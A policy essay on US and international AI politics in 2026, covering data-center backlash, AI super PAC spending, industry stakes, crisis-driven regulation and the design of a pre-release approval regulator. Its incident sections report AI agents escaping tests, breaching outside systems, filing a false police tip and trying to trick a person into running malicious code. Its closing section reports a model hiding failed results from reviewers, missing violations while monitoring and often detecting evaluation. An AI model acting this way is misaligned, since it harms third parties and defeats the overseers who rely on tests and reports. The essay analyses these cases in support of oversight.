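AI was not the main issue in the November 2026 elections. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). But data centers mattered more than AI policy had in any earlier election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. Most people who opposed having a data center nearby voted Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed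 having one nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Campaigns behaved as though the issue could win votes. By the end of the campaign, they and outside groups had spent $311 million on ads mentioning AI data centers, $234 million of it from Democrats, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The figure in early September was just over $45 million, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), although the two counts may not cover the same races. Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the $311 million figure, also says voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points, up from no advantage in August. The group has an interest in that conclusion, but the direction matches the CBS result.

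It is unclear whether anger about data centers will help pass a limit on AI models. Climate Power's poll found that voters blamed data centers for higher energy prices more than any other cause. The group wants technology companies to pay for their own power and grid connections, use new clean energy and give communities a say. A company could meet all three demands and still train any model it liked. Local bans might slow development a little by making computing scarcer, but a developer can often build in another county. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for wider economic grievances. If so, a member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters with a bill about electricity.

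Some polling suggests that candidates can win votes by supporting AI regulation. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI because of the size of the risks. The poll measured stated preference, and the question included the argument for regulation. It does not show how many voters would abandon their party over the issue.

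### AI money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI-related super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

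By late June, the safety side had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by groups opposed to strict rules (Fortune, 2026). Public First could not spend all of its funding on campaigns, because Anthropic stipulated that its donation should not pay for election work (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The table draws on *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

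| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
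| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The money may still have had an effect. Democrats did well almost everywhere, so Republicans who took AI money might have lost by more without it. The networks also put little of their money into contested general-election races, only 5% of direct spending by Sledge's calculation in late October. After the primaries, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which can win goodwill and makes a group's success rate overstate its influence.

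Bores's congressional race is the best test because the two networks fought each other directly. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, apparently to make an example of him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, holds much the same position on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous, though Calvin supports AI safety laws and so has a reason to say this.

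The money may have done more in races that drew less attention. Leading the Future spent over $1 million helping Melissa Bean win a Democratic House primary in Illinois, Fox News reports. In Texas, its Republican arm paid for an ad that praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Such an ad does not change opinions of AI regulation, but it can make a future member of Congress grateful, which could matter in committee work that few voters follow.

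Super PACs also influence lawmakers who fear becoming the next target. The November elections weakened that threat. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left of around $100 million, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But donors could easily replace what was spent, and Innovation Council Action, a group backed by Trump's adviser David Sacks, plans to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

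### What the industry has at stake

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centers, equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. Some of these commitments are 30-year leases. The company has to pay for the building whether or not the law lets it train a larger model, so even a temporary cap could be expensive.

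Limits on AI development could also cost investors money. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan calculated in September 2025 that AI-related stocks had accounted for 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Millions of Americans own those stocks through retirement accounts, so part of the public has a reason to dislike limits as well as a reason to want them. CBS News reported that the stock market fell sharply as voters turned against data centers.

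Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26. OpenAI has postponed its offering beyond 2026 while it continues its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A company whose share price depends on rapid growth will find a slowdown harder to accept, although Anthropic's ownership structure gives its public shareholders very little control.

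Regional jobs are a weaker argument against limits than the total spending suggests. In 2024 the Virginia legislature's audit commission estimated that data centers supported about 74,000 jobs in the state each year, mostly through construction. A typical building needed up to 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 once it opened. Construction workers and their unions therefore have a concentrated interest in continued building, as do local governments, because of the tax revenue.

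Some limits would threaten AI companies' investments more than others. Requiring a 30-day review before a model's release would barely affect data center leases that run for 30 years. A cap on computing for research would still let companies use their chips to serve customers, which might keep most of the data centers busy. But investors are paying for models that do not exist yet, so share prices could fall long before any data center sat unused.

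### The case for not slowing down

The best economic argument against limits is that they would delay help to people who would benefit from better AI. Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." If a future model would speed up the discovery of a cancer drug by a year, delaying the model by a year means that some patients die who would have lived. Nobody can name those patients, so they have no lobby. Olson expected large, scattered groups like this to lose political contests.

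The cost in lost growth could also be very large. Suppose AI would add one percentage point a year to growth in a $30 trillion economy, and a limit delays that boost by a year. Output would then be about 1% lower in every later year, a loss that starts at $300 billion a year and grows with the economy. A mistaken limit might also last, since veto points would make it hard to repeal.

Supporters of limits can accept all of this and still want a delay. In the same example, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. The economist Charles Jones works through a fuller version in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) and finds that how much risk is worth taking depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, even spectacular growth justifies only a small risk of extinction. People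 should accept more risk if AI would also lengthen their lives, because extra years do not lose value in the same way.

People disagree mostly about how dangerous the next models are and whether a delay would make them safer. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that companies would waste the extra time, should oppose a cap. The economic argument against limits is weaker when the limits are narrow. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models during a pause, and many of the gains over the next few years would come from people learning to use models already available.

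### September 2026

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI threatens humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay with a plan to slow the development of advanced AI. He proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and agree, with government help, on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate and to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

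On September 12, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed the call for a slowdown, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026) reported. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be," according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026).

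OpenAI had published its position a few days before the essay. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would continue to support state laws. It wanted common tests, independent assessments, incident reporting and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. It also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Trump objected that it would help China.

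Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named a maximum speed. OpenAI had a new model by September 23, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, just over eight weeks after the endorsements.

The executives may have been sincere despite the releases. Amodei's plan depended on coordination, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers while its competitors keep advancing. This is the best argument for a binding limit on all of them. But the releases show that a shared opinion changes little by itself, even when the people who run the companies hold it.

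Some critics doubted the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few firms writing the rules for everyone else. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

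Gomez's concern has an economic basis. A rule that costs $20 million a year to comply with would take 0.2% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% from one with $100 million. Large companies can gain from such a rule because it burdens smaller competitors more. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, as California does from its heaviest duties, but an exemption does not stop large companies from writing weak rules for themselves.

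The companies' defenders can argue that a good rule is still good if a company profits from it, and that nobody else knows as much about the technology. That expertise is a reason to take evidence from the companies, but not to let them choose the standard or the inspector. Their support for regulation is more credible if it includes provisions that would constrain them, such as a government power to block a release. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national rules and supports state laws, but its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to a network that wants light regulation and no separate state rules. He gave that money personally, but members of Congress are unlikely to care much about the distinction.

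### A coalition that could carry a limit

People who want limits on AI want different things. Progressive Democrats around Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want a ban on superintelligence and are pressing possible presidential candidates to support it (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026). A few Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Celeste Maloy, have backed narrower AI bills. Safety groups have money and draft legislation. Local campaigns against data centers draw both conservatives and liberals (Weigel, *The year tech started losing*, 2026). Workers could be the largest group, since seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

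Environmental rules could divide supporters of AI limits. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to minimize environmental harm from AI, and Republicans cared more about growth and competition with China. Construction unions may support safety tests for models but oppose anything that halts building projects. A bill that combined model testing with clean-power requirements would please many Democrats but probably lose the Republican support it needed.

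The coalition could also split over whether to preempt state laws and how to treat the AI companies. Anthropic's support makes it harder to call a bill anti-technology, but it also strengthens the suspicion that the largest developers are writing their own rules. Hawley and Sanders are unlikely to defend a bill that looks like a favor to those developers.

The most plausible coalition is nearly all of the Democrats, a small group of populist and security-minded Republicans, the safety groups and Anthropic, with OpenAI at least not opposing it. It could unite behind mandatory testing, government power to block dangerous models and a requirement that people stay in control of AI research. "Human control" is the best slogan, because about eight in ten adults support it and support barely differs between the parties. A ban on superintelligence would probably drive away the companies and most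 of the Republicans. Rules on electricity and local consent would do better in a separate bill.

That coalition might find the votes to end a filibuster in the Senate, but it is much less likely to find enough Republicans to override a veto. Republican voters who opposed data centers still voted for their party in November, so Republicans in Congress mostly have little reason to fear losing their seats by siding with Trump on AI.

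## Whether a crisis would make binding limits possible

An AI disaster might persuade the president or enough Republicans in Congress to accept a limit, which lobbying and elections have so far failed to do. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument, about international rules. The paper, written for Chatham House, came out in March 2026, before most of the year's AI incidents, so those incidents are a reasonable test of its argument.

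Wilkinson and colleagues argue that present incentives make binding international coordination close to impossible. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little by accepting outside constraints. China will not open confidential models to foreign inspectors. Middle-sized powers want access to American or Chinese technology and hesitate to regulate it strictly, while international bodies cannot enforce rules. In the authors' view, better summits would not change this, but a crisis might, if it made inaction worse for governments than cooperation. Their examples include AI failures that freeze financial markets and a system escaping human control. They do not hope for a crisis, and they call preparing for one second-best to agreeing on rules in advance.

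### How a crisis could change the votes

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments can ignore an issue for years and then act within months. Officials have to take the problem seriously, someone has to have worked out a proposal, and the political mood has to favor action. These conditions usually develop separately. When they coincide, a "policy window" opens, and people who have pushed a proposal for years can get it through. The window closes when attention moves on. A disaster draws officials' attention to the problem and may change the political mood, but someone still has to work out a proposal.

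Thomas Birkland, whom Wilkinson and colleagues cite, studied the disasters themselves. What he calls a "focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or points to greater harm to come, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. The timing matters because officials and companies usually have some control over what becomes a public issue. When everyone hears about an oil spill on the same day, the oil company can't decide how to describe it before its critics start asking questions.

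A crisis usually changes the minds of the people who can block a law but leaves them with the power to do so. A president who came to favor limits after an accident would make a stricter law possible, just as a newly elected president who favored them might.

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, four conditions determine what a crisis produces. People must see the event as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure. Someone must have the authority to act quickly, and others must accept that authority as legitimate. Laws, institutions or emergency procedures for carrying out the decisions must already exist, because crises rarely create them. And enough governments and companies must still want the reform after the alarm has passed. The crisis most likely to lead to reform would also hurt all the major powers about equally, so that none could blame a rival or profit from a rival's losses.

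### What earlier crises produced

Wilkinson and colleagues examine the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, and mention the Chernobyl nuclear accident more briefly.

| Crisis | First results | Lasting constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance, September 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994, without penalties |
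| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Bank rescues; Financial Stability Board, 2009 | Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and Basel III capital standards, both 2010 |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Informal sharing of information between companies and governments | Reforms inside Britain, little internationally |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Separate national measures | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, with important parts vague or non-binding |

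The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, and the other sets out how countries request and offer help. Negotiators could move fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already gave them a place to meet.

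Countries did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. Its members report on their plants and review one another's reports, but a country that falls short faces no penalty. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed binding design requirements, but in 2015 the members settled for a declaration with no legal force.

A government that promises to report accidents has to do almost nothing until it has one, and all its neighbors benefit. Meeting a safety standard costs money every year and gives foreigners a say in a national industry. A duty to report AI incidents and a cap on training differ in the same way. If governments responded to an AI disaster in 2027 on the nuclear timetable, they would agree to report incidents that same year and agree on a weak safety treaty in 2035. One case can't establish a timetable, but an agreement on reporting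 seems likely to come first.

The financial crisis is the best evidence that a disaster can produce real constraints quickly. Within about two years of Lehman Brothers' collapse, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and regulators from the main economies agreed on Basel III, which makes banks hold more capital against losses. Regulators also began to score the largest banks, and a high enough score automatically brings closer supervision and an extra capital requirement, much as a compute threshold triggers duties for an AI developer. Wilkinson and colleagues say the response was fast because losses hit every major economy at once, experts understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries already had strong powers.

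Binding limits on AI would be harder to enact than the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Governments had just rescued the banks, which gave them leverage that they do not have over AI companies. Neither the Financial Stability Board nor the Basel standards legally bind any country, so each government bound its own banks through its own laws. Governments could do the same with AI, but only if they have AI developers to bind. Poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis and had little say in the new rules.

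WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain centralized its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, so the obvious lesson was to update computers, and few people concluded that governments should restrict software makers.

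COVID-19 did the most harm of these crises but did not produce the strongest rules. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of the true toll range from about 19 to 36 million. But the World Health Organization could not compel anyone, and governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their cases to show different kinds of response, so we can't use them to estimate how often a crisis leads to binding rules, but they do show that a great deal of harm is not enough to produce such rules.

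### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) repeatedly acted outside their instructions or broke out of tests.

| Incident | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages | May | OpenAI did not file the report that EU law requires |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI told the government in September |
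| OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face told OpenAI, according to California's lawsuit |
| Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test | Summer | Google confirmed it in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| Anthropic's agents sent police a false murder tip and submitted a federal form against instructions | Before October 9 | Anthropic disclosed it |

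The details come from *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), and *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). In August, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen similar behavior in its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic agents took unauthorized actions, and one tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

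These were weak focusing events by Birkland's definition. The direct harm was small, and most of the breaches Fischer and Presta describe exposed no personal data. The companies also usually knew about the incidents before anyone else did. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. A company that controls the date of disclosure can investigate, prepare an explanation and announce new safeguards along with the bad news. Reporting deadlines would therefore make later incidents harder to play down, as well as informing regulators.

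People can also use AI to attack others, for example by searching for software flaws. In October, security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

This danger makes a weaker case for limits on frontier models than the escaped agents do. Attackers can use models that anyone can download, which a new law could not recall. Ordinary security practice also protects against many attacks, as it could have against WannaCry. The cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urge organizations to install updates faster, expose fewer systems and tighten access, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*.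 Faster updates matter because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

### What governments did about them

Australia reacted most strongly, although the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. By September 25, days after the breach became public, officials were discussing laws that would start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported that the government announced a new AI safety regulator and mandatory reporting on November 10. Other planned duties include security controls, independent evaluation of models and published safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier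 model security obligations*.

The prime minister's department had been more cautious in its review of the breach. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the episode a "galvanising opportunity" but recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. It also suggests looking at new criminal penalties. According to Information Age, one possible offense would cover a company that develops a model that does harm and has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament has not yet enacted any of this, and none of the announced duties would cap training or require approval before a release. Australia could not stop OpenAI from training a model in any case.

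The EU already had a law, the AI Act, and its power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began on August 2, days after the Hugging Face attack became known. Lawmakers had set that timetable in 2024. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It later judged that the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the summer's incidents was insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls what followed an investigation, but the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, spoke only of requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,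 Anthropic* (2026).

The office can restrict or recall a model on the EU market. Lawyers disagree about whether it can use that power on a model still in testing, where most of these incidents began. The definition of a "serious incident" may not cover them either, since it requires consequences such as injury, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

In the United States, the incidents led to promises, lawsuits and inquiries under older laws. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. The main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intended the unauthorized access, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. In September, the six leading developers signed the voluntary White House accord and several of their chief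 executives called for a slowdown, but the Senate's bipartisan talks stalled before the month ended. The only binding American restriction of the year, the June export controls on Anthropic's models, followed an announcement about what a model could do, not an accident.

How officials describe the incidents also affects what they do next. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. That is good for accountability, because a company can't blame its software. But it also presents each incident as one firm's negligence, which courts and consumer agencies can already punish. People are more likely to demand a general limit if they think no company can reliably control these systems.

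The events of 2026 fit the Chatham House paper fairly well. Governments turned first to laws and agencies they already had, and where they planned new rules, they began with reporting and testing. But nothing that happened that year was on the scale Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind, so these responses don't show whether a real crisis would produce a limit.

### Reasons not to count on a crisis

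Laws that legislators write in a hurry are often bad. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with one senator voting against it. Intelligence agencies later relied on one of its sections to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the act had never authorized the program. Wilkinson and colleagues accept the general point, so they want courts and legislatures to check any emergency powers. An expiry date would also help, because legislators would have to defend the law again once they were calmer.

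A crisis could also push policy away from limits. After a wave of AI-enabled attacks, defenders want better AI. When Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, announced the new rules, he said the country must use the technology "to find vulnerabilities before others do." An attack by a rival state would create even more pressure to build stronger models faster.

People who fear losing control of AI altogether worry that the first real disaster might leave nobody able to learn from it. Suppose a government will act only after three serious accidents, and each independently has a 10% chance of being too large to recover from. The risk of an unrecoverable accident before the government acts is then 27% (1 − 0.9³). Acting after the first accident would cut that risk to 10%. This is a strong argument against waiting for a disaster, and Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend waiting. It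 is also a reason to treat harmless escapes like those of 2026 as the accidents to learn from.

Governments have sometimes agreed on limits without a disaster, as in several arms control treaties and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Two years earlier, scientists had reported a hole in that layer over Antarctica. This was an alarming measurement rather than a catastrophe, and chemical companies expected to be able to sell substitutes. No single measurement has similarly convinced both the US and Chinese governments that AI is dangerous. But the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed SB 53 in 2025, before any of the incidents described here. These laws show that legislators can act on AI without a disaster, but because they mostly require testing and disclosure, they do not disprove the claim that binding international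 limits would require one.

### What could be ready beforehand

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments and companies to prepare now, so that nobody has to improvise later. Some of what they recommend already exists.

| Preparation | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A draft treaty | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's text | A version that governments have negotiated |
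| "Red lines" that trigger a response | A 2025 appeal by more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts | Agreement between states on where the lines are |
| A trusted technical authority | AI safety institutes that test models | A formal role in a crisis |
| Emergency powers | EU powers to restrict or recall models; US export controls | Clear authority over models still in testing |
| Ways to stop a model | Companies can shut down models they host | Any way to recall a model that people have downloaded |
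| Fast information | Reporting duties in the EU and California | Definitions that cover near misses |
| An agreed account of the cause | METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack | A right to investigate without the company's consent |

They also recommend that officials rehearse a crisis and that governments set up emergency lines with each other, the most valuable of which would connect Washington and Beijing.

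The lack of a drafted treaty matters most for international limits. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to more chemicals. A US-led draft had been ready for years, so governments could move relatively quickly once they were willing. An AI treaty would need separable parts, because different crises, such as a bank failure or an engineered virus, call for different measures. Governments could also negotiate the wording without promising to sign, which is easier when they are not under pressure.

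Domestic law is further along than international law. If a crisis came in 2027, Congress could choose among several bills already in draft, including the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Diplomats would have to start with a text written by a campaign group.

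## A public body able to check the companies

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act, a public body would have to carry it out, and no government has one that could do the whole job. Britain has capable testers without legal powers, the EU has legal powers but few testers, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are, has little of either. Money and better laws would fix much of this, but nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a model will behave as its developer intends.

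### Pre-release approval, step by step

The process begins before a model is finished and lasts as long as anyone uses it.

| Step | People and equipment | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Receive notice | A few analysts who follow training runs | A duty on developers to report, with a penalty for silence |
| Get access | Security engineers, cleared staff, protected computers | Power to demand the model, internal versions and records |
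| Test | Specialists in hacking, biology and AI behavior, and a large computing budget | Power to choose the tests |
| Judge the result | Senior scientists who did not run the tests | A published standard |
| Decide | Lawyers and an accountable official | Power to approve, refuse or set conditions |
| Hear an appeal | Judges with technical advisers and clearance to see secret evidence | A right to written reasons and a fast hearing |
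| Monitor | Investigators | Incident reports and power to withdraw approval |

The notice has to come early enough to cover the company's internal use of the model as well as its release. The regulator also needs access to versions of the model that customers won't get. Testers want one that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because refusals hide what the model could do if someone got around them, and earlier ones that show how training changed its behavior. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, including gaps in legal powers to get access to models and in controls on training and internal use.

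If testers use the company's computers, the company may see the test questions and train the model on them. If the regulator runs a copy of the model on government computers, its questions stay secret, but foreign spies have another place to steal the model from. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. A regulator would need at least this much protection. Some of its staff would also need security clearances, because testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge.

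If six developers each submit four models a year and each review takes 30 days, the regulator will have about two reviews under way on an average day. But companies often release models in response to each other, so it may need to handle six at once. With 15 testers on each model, it would then need 90 testers, plus lawyers, security staff and investigators. If testers set each model 1,000 tasks, run each task ten times and spend $20 on computing per run, the computing will cost $200,000 per model and $4.8 million a year. These numbers are only illustrative, and long tasks for AI agents could cost far more.

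When the regulator judges the results, it could ask whether a model gives an attacker much more help than products already on the market. That test lets the danger grow with each approval, which a fixed standard avoids. If each new model may offer 10% more help than the last, the help more than doubles after eight approvals (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

A court hearing an appeal would probably check whether the regulator had followed its own standard and had evidence for its decision, rather than repeat the tests. The hearing would have to come within weeks, because a model can lose much of its commercial value during an ordinary lawsuit.

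The regulator has to keep checking models after it approves them, since users connect them to new tools and find ways past their safeguards. It can withdraw approval from a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so it should ask for more evidence before approving a downloadable model.

### What the existing bodies can do

| Body | Known resources | What it can compel |
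|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million from Congress for the 2026 budget year | Nothing. It tests models by agreement |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Nothing. It tests models by agreement |
| EU AI Office | 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models in 2026, and over 125 in the whole office in 2025 | Information, access to models, and their restriction or recall, backed by fines |

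Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Other countries' institutes use its testing software. The institute, which describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government," has attracted leading technical experts despite paying less than private companies do.

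The British institute depends on the companies' cooperation. In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days and had no legal means of ending the delay sooner. A delay that long would use up more than half of a 30-day review.

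CAISI also lacks formal power, though its government can pressure companies in other ways. The EU AI Office can compel companies to provide what the other two bodies can only request. But its powers mostly cover models on the European market, and EU law does not require developers to wait for approval.

The companies spend far more than this. By Chatham House's account, £100 million a week is a low figure for a major lab. At that rate, a company would spend the British institute's yearly budget in less than five days and CAISI's $10 million in about half a day.

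That comparison overstates the problem, because testing a model costs much less than building one. A better comparison is between the people and tools on each side. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. By that measure, a regulator that matched the company's researchers in number and pay, but had no agents, would have about a third of the company's research resources. The regulator would have to buy AI help, probably from the companies it was checking.

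Experts are also scarce. One organization, METR, has assessed risks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. If three governments set up regulators at once, they would compete for many of the same people.

### The letter of November 29

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the British institute's directors, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on November 29, 2026. In a passage that Faisal quotes, they warned that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. They thought capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

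Their warning is about ruling out bad behavior. A technique can still make it rarer, and most models do what people ask most of the time. Aircraft engineers can't rule out failure either, but they can estimate how often a part will fail, and nobody can make a comparable estimate for an AI agent. American rules for large airliners depend on such estimates, since they accept a catastrophic failure only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours.

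The institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows why. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it checked transcripts for safety violations, it missed known violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see a chain of thought (a model's written reasoning). This is a problem for a regulator hoping to hand some of the checking to AI. In 85% of runs, the model also suspected that it was being examined.

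Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 50, but only when it does not suspect a test. In 200 ordinary runs, testers would have a 98% chance of seeing the behavior at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If the model suspects a test in 85% of those runs, only 30 can reveal the behavior and the chance falls to 45%, so an inspector would be more likely to pass the model than to catch the problem. Such a high rate of suspicion makes a clean result much harder to trust, though it does not prove the result wrong, because a model that suspects a test might behave the same way anyway.

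The most important choice in the law is therefore who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must prove that its model is safe, an honest regulator may have to refuse every advanced model, which would make the approval rule a ban. If the regulator must instead prove that a model is dangerous, it may have to approve models that nobody understands.

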